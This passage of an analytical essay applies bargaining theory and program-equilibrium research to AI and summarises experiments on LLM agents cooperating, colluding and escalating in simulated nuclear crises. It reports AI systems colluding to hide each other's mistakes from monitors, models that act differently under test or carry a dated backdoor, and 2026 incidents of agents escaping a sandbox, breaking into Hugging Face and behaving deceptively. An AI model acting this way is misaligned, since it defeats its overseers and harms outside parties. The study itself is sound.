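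A state may also knowingly risk war. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 30 rather than 10. B will accept a demand for 70 either way, but will accept 90 only if its costs are high. Demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A on average, which is more than 70, so A does so and runs a 40% risk of war. B can say that its costs are low, but it would say so even if they were high. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state may have to do something expensive, such as mobilising its army, but this can itself start the war it wanted to avoid.

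### Mediators that can read secrets

Like the ten banks, A and B would have reason to lie to a confidential AI mediator. Suppose the mediator asks each for the smallest share they would accept, then suggests the midpoint of the bargaining range. If both answer honestly, A says 50, B says 30, and the mediator suggests 60 for A. If A says 65 instead, the midpoint rises to 67.5. B can gain the same way by saying 45. But if both exaggerate, their demands add up to 110, and the mediator reports that no deal exists.

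The mediator would therefore help more if it could check what each side tells it as well as keep it secret. Assadi suggests that cryptography or privacy-preserving machine learning might one day let states release all the information that matters for a bargain and nothing else. In 1904 such a system could have read both armies' plans, simulated the campaign many times, and reported to both governments only that the chances were about even. Russia would then have had reason to compromise, without learning where Japan meant to attack.

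Even that one number would have revealed something, though, because a Russian general who had expected an easy victory would have started looking for what he had missed. Japan would also have had to trust the mediator with its plans, and Russia would have had to trust that the plans were real.

States that rely on bluff would probably refuse inspection. But if strong states routinely agreed to it, refusing would start to look like weakness, so the practice might spread. Inspection would work best for things that leave physical traces, such as missile stockpiles, and worst for a leader's resolve.

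### Shifts in power

Even a perfect mediator would not solve the commitment problem. Suppose the prize is a permanent income worth 100 in total, and each state values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. This year's income is then worth 10, and all later income is worth 90. A is about to finish an AI system that will raise its chance of winning a war from 60% to 90%. If B fights now, it has a 40% chance of winning 100 and loses 10 from the fighting, so it can expect 30. Once A has the system, B's chance falls to 10% and it can expect 0 from fighting, so A could demand everything. The most A can credibly offer B now is therefore this year's income of 10. That is less than 30, so B attacks.

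Both would prefer a lasting split, but A can't credibly promise not to use its new strength. With these numbers, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above about 68%. Fearon stresses that a declining state can have reason enough to attack even if it doesn't fear invasion, because it would have to accept worse terms in peacetime.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and argues that states may go to war to stop a rival from getting it first. The danger depends on whether B believes that A's lead would last and that an attack could prevent that lead, and on how much B would lose in a war. If A had nuclear weapons and B expected to lose more than 30 by fighting, B would do better to wait.

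A could also give away some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes compensated their rivals, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid being attacked. An AI system is easier to share than a province because engineers can copy it in hours. But A would lose its advantage, and B would need to know that the system it received was the one A actually uses.

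A large advantage for whoever attacks first has a similar effect. Suppose A would win 75% of the wars it started but only 45% of those that B started. A would then need at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B would need at least 45. An AI system that could disable an enemy's defences in a few minutes might create an advantage of this size. Fearon doubts that such advantages often rule out every deal, or that they did so even in 1914, but they leave less room for error in the bargaining.

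### Temptation and detection

When the two-state game repeated every year, the threat of permanent retaliation was enough to stop a state from cheating if it gave next year at least half as much weight as this one. That threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. Let *T* be the payoff to a state in a year when it adopts and the other refrains, which was 4 before, and *d* the weight it gives to next year. If the other payoffs stay the same, the state refrains when

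*d* ≥ (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 2)

If AI makes the technology more powerful and raises *T* to 6, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A state that gives next year a weight of 0.64 would not have cheated before, but now it will.

AI could also expose cheating sooner, for example by searching satellite images and shipping records that no human team has time to review. If detection takes six months instead of a year, the weight the state gives to a date six months away is what counts. This weight is √0.64, or 0.8, which is above 0.75, so the state again refrains from cheating.

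The same state can resist much stronger temptations as detection gets faster:

| Time to detect cheating | Weight on that date | Highest *T* at which the state refrains |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.64 | 4.8 |
| Six months | 0.80 | 7.0 |
| Three months | 0.89 | 11.5 |
| One month | 0.96 | 29.4 |

These figures may be too encouraging, because faster research would also let a cheater achieve more before anyone notices. Quicker detection might offset only part of that advantage.

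It doesn't help if the first breach is decisive. Fearon compares this case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on the threat of later retaliation, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate. AI is therefore more likely to strengthen agreements on things that take years to build, like the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, than agreements on software that a state can change overnight.

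False alarms are another problem. A monitoring system that wrongly reports a breach in 1% of months has about a 45% chance of doing so at least once in five years. Rivals who had promised permanent retaliation would then end a treaty that both had kept. They could retaliate for a limited period instead, but that would deter breaches less.

### Deposits and treaty machines

Fines can deter even impatient states, but when *T* is 6 they must be three times as large as before, and a sovereign state may refuse to pay. Assadi cites a proposal by the political scientist Jon Hovi and his collaborators that countries joining an environmental treaty should place large sums in escrow, where a third party holds the money until they have kept their side of the deal. Assadi thinks peace treaties could use the same method.

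The parties would still need to agree on who holds the deposits and who decides whether a breach has happened. Software can already release money automatically when set conditions are met, although Assadi says that criminals are the main users of such escrow services. But the software needs a source of information on whether those conditions have been met. An AI arbiter could examine the evidence quickly and cheaply, but each government would want to know who had trained it.

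A deposit must also be large compared with what is at stake. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. This suggests that a government will accept a very large financial loss if it thinks its security or ambitions matter more. It wasn't a fair test of escrow, though, because nobody had agreed on the penalty beforehand and Russia may not have expected it.

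Rivals might instead build machines to enforce their agreement. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", an idea from Bostrom and Shulman, which would act on their own against whichever side broke the rules. Nobody could bribe the bots or appeal to their patriotism. Such a system might, for example, run a shared chip factory and stop deliveries to a state that had exceeded an agreed limit.

But each side could sabotage the machine while helping to build it. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert readers but secretly does something else. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that tries to reduce nuclear dangers, on a disarmament scenario. A detector had to compare an object with a real warhead and answer only "yes" or "no", so that inspectors would not learn the design. The winning program changed how much of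 the data the detector analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A state could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

The trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about what code does. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and according to Assadi's paper, the parties could still misinterpret a program they had written together. AI could help both reviewers looking for hidden flaws and saboteurs trying to hide them.

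The two states would also have to decide who can turn the machine off. If either can do it alone, the machine binds nobody, but if neither can, they may be stuck with a bad treaty. They could require both governments to consent to a shutdown, as they would for an ordinary amendment. Even then, a machine strong enough to punish a great power would be tempting to capture.

### Programs that read each other's code

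AI systems might not need an enforcer if they could prove to each other what they would do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) imagines players who choose computer programs to act for them, where each program can read the other before deciding. In the two-state game, A and B could both submit a program that refrains if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise adopts. Both then refrain and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program adopts, and A gets at most 2. Neither state gains by changing its program, even though they play only once.

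Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Many deals meet that condition, including some very unequal ones, so the rivals still have to agree which one to write into their programs.

Requiring identical programs is also impractical. Adding a comment that has no effect on what the program does would be enough to end the cooperation, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore designed a program called FairBot, which refrains if it can find a mathematical proof that the other side will refrain towards it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but they do cooperate:

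1. Let *X* be the statement that both programs refrain.
2. Suppose there is a proof of *X*. It proves that B's program refrains, so A's program finds it and refrains. It also proves that A's program refrains, so B's program does the same.
3. So if there is a proof of *X*, then *X* is true. Anyone can work this out by reading the two programs.
4. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and can prove "if there is a proof of *X*, then *X* is true" can also prove *X*.
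5. A proof of *X* therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both refrain.

The two programs can be written in different languages. If its logic is sound, FairBot can't be cheated, because it refrains only when it has proved that the other program will too. Barasz and colleagues designed a tougher version, PrudentBot, which refrains when it faces FairBot or itself but takes advantage of a program that refrains no matter what others do.

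A real program can only search for proofs up to some length. If the limit were ten characters, it couldn't even prove that a program with the single instruction "adopt" will adopt. FairBot still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. But *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) found that such programs are hard to predict even when everyone can read them. For example, a program that refrains unless it can prove that the other side will adopt seems more generous than FairBot, but when two of these programs meet, both adopt. The same five steps show why, with *X* now the statement that both adopt.

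In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved an open problem by proving that when the generous program meets the strict one, the strict program adopts and the generous one refrains. They checked the proof by computer. A government that chose the friendlier-looking generous program could therefore end up with the worst result in the game.

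Programs can also run each other instead of looking for proofs. If two programs did only this, they would never finish, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it. One remedy is for each program to cooperate without running a simulation with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise to simulate the other program and copy what it does. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 rounds on average. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this kind of program more robust than one that looks for exact copies, because it treats two programs alike if they behave alike. Language models can already write programs that read an opponent's code and adapt to it, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

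### What a rival can see

Some writers expect very advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly, because they could alter themselves to keep a promise and then show their code as proof. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident of this. A modern AI system's code is mostly numbers produced by training, and may be no easier to read than a brain. Future systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent, but only if the benefits of cooperating outweighed the drawbacks of the redesign.

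Partial transparency may still be useful. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs with only partial information about each other, more information led to more cooperation. But they also proved that information can be useless if both states can always swap the program they have shown for one that looks the same to their rival but acts differently. The only stable outcomes in which each state commits to a single program are then those of the original game. In the two-state game, both adopt.

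This theorem applies to much of what rivals might try. B could test A's system in a thousand simulated crises, but that would prove little if the system could tell a test from a real crisis. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores cooperation based on how similar two programs are, so neither has to understand the other. But the similarity measure has to detect the differences that affect cooperation. For example, two states could run almost identical models, one of which had learned to break the treaty on a certain date.

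A state might also show one program and run another. Some chips can certify which program they are running, although both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. The certificate also covers only that chip, so a government could show an AI commander that keeps every promise and then send its own orders through a general.

A promise made through an AI system binds a state only if its leaders can't overrule the system. If they can, the promise is no more binding than one made without AI. But leaders may have good reasons to keep that power, since the system could be wrong about what is happening or about what they want. This makes the trade unattractive for rivals, who can make their promises more believable this way only by giving up the ability to change their minds.

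Transparency can also help AI systems cooperate against the people who rely on them. Duclaux and colleagues had this danger in mind because developers sometimes use one AI system to check another. If each system can read the other well enough to trust it, the two may agree to hide each other's mistakes.

### Committing too early

The power to make binding commitments can itself cause a conflict. In the dispute over the prize of 100, suppose A publicly binds itself to fight unless it gets 65. B's best response is to accept 35, which is more than the 30 it expects from war. But if B first binds itself to fight unless it gets 45, A's best response is to accept 55. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does. If both commit before hearing from each other, their demands add up to 110 and they fight, although each knew that a deal was possible.

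DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how AI systems might get into this situation. They could bind themselves in ways that people can't, for example by handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow a fixed rule. To show that early demands would not influence it, a system might even refuse to find out what its rival had committed to. This is risky, because the rival might be doing the same.

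Commitments can be more flexible than this. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, but otherwise accepts half. A program could also include a renegotiation clause. If A demanded 65 and B demanded 45, and both programs had such a clause, they might settle on 60 and 40 instead of fighting. But the clause would have to leave some penalty for greedy demands, or each side would lose nothing by asking for more.

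DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information, agreements among more than two parties, and the choices of AI developers. Those choices could matter a great deal, since developers might train their systems not to make early threats. The model also assumes that every commitment is fully believable, which is far from true of today's systems. For now, promises that no one believes are a bigger problem for rivals than promises that bind them too tightly.

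That gives them some time to agree on rules. They could promise, for instance, that neither will bind an AI system to a demand until both can inspect each other's commitments. This may be easier to enforce than a limit on weapons, because a weapon kept secret can still win a war, while a commitment puts pressure on a rival only if the rival knows about it. A state that announced one would be admitting that it had broken the rule.

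## Do AI agents cooperate when defection pays?

A rule against early threats would be easier to keep if AI systems had little inclination to make them. Researchers study this mostly by having language models play games against one another. In these games, a player "defects" when it benefits itself at the others' expense, as a state does when it adopts a weapon that both sides would be better off without.

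Recent models defect almost every time when they play a game only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Each model was told to maximise its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash usually defected 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the games.

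### From overfishing to free-riding

Models from 2024 often failed for a simpler reason. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of an AI model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining fish double. The five can take 10 tons each forever, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 15 tons, only 25 tons are left. These grow to 50, and a second catch of the same size empties the lake.

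Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this problem and on similar ones about grazing and river pollution, with five runs of each. GPT-4o did best, but it preserved the resource for a full year in only 8 of its 15 runs. Most models never did, and several used everything up in the first month. They seemed unable to work out how their catches would affect the future stock. The agents did much better when the prompt warned them that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025, gives the wording). Letting the agents talk to each other also reduced overuse by 21%.

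Better arithmetic doesn't help if a player understands the problem and still gains by taking more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. The agents could keep their tokens or put them in a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it earns most by "free-riding", or contributing nothing. The agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

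Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people had in an earlier experiment. o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering, contributed an average of 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Its explanations for these low contributions often used the language of game theory. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, never free-rode at its medium setting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could also afford only one run each for two of the five reasoning set-ups.

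Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models also defect when they answer without reasoning. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

### What makes selfish agents cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games but kept the same models and selfish instruction. In the table, 0% is what the players earn if all defect, and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

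| Rule added | Share of the possible gain | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner for many rounds | 59% | 99% |
| New partner each round, with a record of its past play | 32% | Not measured |
| The same, with its past partners' records too | 23% | Not measured |
| A mediator that can play for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

A mediator is a program that acts for any model that delegates its decision to it, following a plan everyone can read in advance. For example, it might cooperate if every model delegates and defect otherwise. The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

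In the two-state game, a contract works like a fine paid to the other side. Suppose A and B agree that a state that adopts the technology pays the other 2. Whatever B does, A then gets 3 if it refrains and 2 if it adopts, so A refrains. B refrains for the same reason.

But the researchers' software collected the payments and made the mediator follow its plan, and rival states have no such enforcer. Repeated play with the same partner doesn't need one, so its 59% result is more relevant to states. That figure rose to 99% as users switched models, which is also encouraging. When no rule was added, the same switching eliminated GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and left everyone worse off. Competition between models can spread or destroy cooperation, depending on the rules.

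### A race between AI companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) studied a game closer to the adoption of technology. In each round, two imaginary AI companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moves a company forward by 1, while unsafe development moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more immediately. The race ends at a random point after at least five rounds, and the company in front wins a prize of 100.

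The winner may then lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, a winner that chose unsafe development in half the rounds has a 45% chance of losing everything. The company that comes second does not face this risk.

Whether AI agents race more recklessly than people depends on the model. In the first five rounds, 340 human players chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Among AI agents, with 60 players for each model, the figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

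People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model usually did. If most companies in an industry relied on one model, its tendencies could determine how the whole industry behaved, and an update could change that behavior all at once.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with people, attributes unsafe choices to a rival's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as to a taste for risk. Pham and colleagues found that a rival's last move was also the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices. The gap between the two companies mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

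Some models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. They didn't give the larger models this test, so it is unclear how many of the choices were informed.

### Competing for customers and votes

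Assadi expects uncontrolled competition to remove restraint from AI systems. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a similar process on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, and 20 simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred. They then trained each model on its winning pitches. El and Zou did the same with election messages and social media posts.

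Training made the models more persuasive. In one version, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 56% of the time, and human readers preferred them at about the same rate. Dishonest or harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. False claims in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%.

These percentages look less dramatic next to the actual rates. The share of Qwen's posts that were false rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about one more in every 300. Its false social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even as its posts won more readers.

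In one version of the training, Qwen's misleading sales pitches became 40% more common, but the trained model won only 50.5% of its contests with the untrained one. The experiment is good evidence that selecting for success can reduce honesty even if no one intends it. The evidence that honest sellers must lose is weaker, since the trained models gained customers while over 97% of their pitches remained accurate.

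### Agents that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first checked whether models can understand an opponent's program. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and disguising the names in the code made little difference.

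They then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other, and let them rewrite the programs after seeing their opponent's. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, cooperative agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but so could deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could take coins belonging to the other player, agents that only maximised their own score took over the population.

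The programs relied on reading their opponent's code mostly in the first round. In later rounds, the agents wrote programs that responded more to what the opponent had done. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) notes a similar outcome in a 2013 tournament, where the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Full transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues list 21 equilibria for one set of eight programs. Sixteen are fully cooperative, but some involve no cooperation at all.

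### Prices and bargains

When sellers cooperate, their customers may face higher prices. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one program cut its price, the other responded with a cut, and both then gradually raised their prices again. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that GPT-4 also set high prices. None of the instructions it received asked for collusion, but small changes to them affected how high the prices went.

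Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices.

There is less evidence on agents that bargain for particular people. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. A person's results could therefore depend on how well they, or whoever they hired, wrote the instructions.

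AI mediation has had some success with people. In experiments with the Habermas Machine, groups in Britain discussed divisive public questions, and participants preferred its summaries of their common ground to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But unlike rivals in an arms negotiation, they didn't have to give up anything valuable and had little reason to lie.

### Simulated nuclear crises

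In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The other side reduced its level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a random accident in the simulation raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the highest level.

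GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale, which goes up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. This fits the theory of repeated games, since nobody can retaliate after the last turn. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the storyline.

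The opponent also mattered. When two copies of GPT-5.2 faced each other in an open-ended crisis, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh.

Models seem much more cautious when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

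Game length explains part of the contrast with Payne's results. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn gives a 28% chance of at least one use per game. But GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study. The format probably explains the rest of the difference. Payne's models had an opponent to beat, a leader's personality to play and, in some games, a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

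Jensen and colleagues also asked models whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM refused in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE agreed in 59%. The models could only accept or refuse, so these figures may understate their support for cooperation. When a small follow-up added the option "none of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

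A government would struggle to rely on an AI model's advice about escalation in a crisis. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

### Prompts, versions and training

Across these experiments, agents respond strongly to what the game rewards, but the same model can behave very differently between studies. GPT-4o was the best at preserving fish in GovSim and never free-rode in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. But it free-rode about 80% of the time in a public goods game run by Tewolde and colleagues, who told it to maximise its own points. The other two studies gave it neutral instructions. The public goods game also had only one round, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

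Pham and colleagues varied the prompt more directly. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race among three to five companies, it chose unsafe development in 6% of rounds if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63% if it described a bold one. That difference is almost as large as the one between the safest and the most reckless models in the two-company race.

Even with the same prompt, behaviour depends on the version of the model. All six models in *CoopEval* received the same selfish instruction, and the newer ones followed it much more consistently than GPT-4o. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier work, describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. That description now looks out of date, at least for models told to maximise their own score.

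Researchers know less about the effect of training, because companies rarely publish enough detail. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 held back because OpenAI had trained it on human ratings that favour harmless answers, but he can't check this. El and Zou provide the clearest evidence, because they changed the training themselves and measured the result, but their models were far smaller than those companies now use as agents.

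### From games to decisions about technology

A company or government that adopts a technology faces consequences that a game can't reproduce. An agent loses nothing when its imaginary country is destroyed, and it may treat the crisis as a story or a puzzle. Experiments with people who play for small sums have a similar weakness. The payoffs in the games are also exact, whereas real rivals often disagree about what a new technology would do. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often real institutions would adopt a dangerous technology.

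Comparisons within an experiment are more informative because the artificial setting affects both sides. The same models captured 7% of the possible gain without added rules and 80% with contracts. This is decent evidence that AI agents can design agreements and use them well once somebody enforces them.

Real agents will also have owners, and Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that collective action problems remain even when agents serve their owners competently. An instruction to maximise points is a crude version of what a firm might tell its agent, and models increasingly follow such instructions. People sometimes cooperate in these games out of fairness or guilt even when it costs them money. If they delegate the decision to an agent that considers only their score, that restraint may disappear.

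Owners could instead ask their agents for restraint, and the experiments with prompts suggest that many agents would comply. Owners could also overrule a reckless agent, which nobody could do in Payne's crises or in the race between AI companies. Researchers could test whether delegation itself makes a race worse by having people play the race for real money, some by themselves and others through agents they could instruct and overrule.

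Such an experiment would need to run long enough for owners to switch agents. A firm might start with a cautious agent and replace it after losing a few contracts to a bolder rival. Tewolde and colleagues simulated that kind of switching and found that almost no cooperation remained without added rules.

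## Can developers and governments choose the pace of AI?

AI companies face much the same pressure as a firm tempted to replace its cautious agent. If one slows down, customers and investors can move to a rival that hasn't. Yet in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, both asked for limits on how fast AI improves. A slower pace would be good evidence that rivals can choose when a technology with large, quick rewards arrives. It would not refute Barnett and colleagues, who concede that governments can delay such a technology.

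### Why the companies race

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and some unrelated items, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Spending on this scale makes delay expensive. If a company buys $10 billion of chips that will be out of date in five years, leaving them idle for six months costs it $1 billion, not counting any lost customers. It could recover some of that by using the chips to run existing models.

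The expected rewards are also very large. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

American companies and officials also worry about China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But China has far less computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) finds that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The United States may therefore have some room to slow down, but nobody knows how much.

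As AI does more of the work of AI research, a lead over competitors becomes more valuable. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Progress doesn't necessarily speed up as much as code output does. But if research did become four times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two years of progress at the old speed.

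Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI concentrates on automating AI research because it sees this as "the only way to remain at the frontier". He adds that he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly speed up the research, especially in the short term. He is reasoning like a player in a prisoner's dilemma who sees that everyone would do better by holding back, but that anyone who does so alone will lose out.

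### Companies that hold back alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause alone, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By June it favoured a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

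Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a joint pause. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics, and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that it really wanted to slow down. OpenAI replied the same month that no single lab should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

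Competition seems to have undone Anthropic's original promise, much as a determinist would expect. The promise was also weak from the start, because Anthropic judged whether it applied and could withdraw it at any time. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, still says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely, but that promise is weak for the same reasons.

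OpenAI has given up more in practice. In the summer of 2026, a group of its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The company later said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

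Late that month, news emerged that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

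These decisions are better evidence of restraint than Anthropic's promise, since OpenAI gave up one model and some weeks of sales while its rivals kept working and didn't have to do the same. But customers don't want a deceptive agent either, so the delay may partly have been ordinary quality control. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Letting outsiders check

The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed OpenAI's competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He argued that delaying critical levels of AI capability by even one or two years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time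 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now have this access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

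Amodei models the evaluators on the government supervisors who have long worked inside banks. The evaluators make a company's promises easier to believe because they could see it break one. Unlike bank supervisors, though, they have no power to punish the company.

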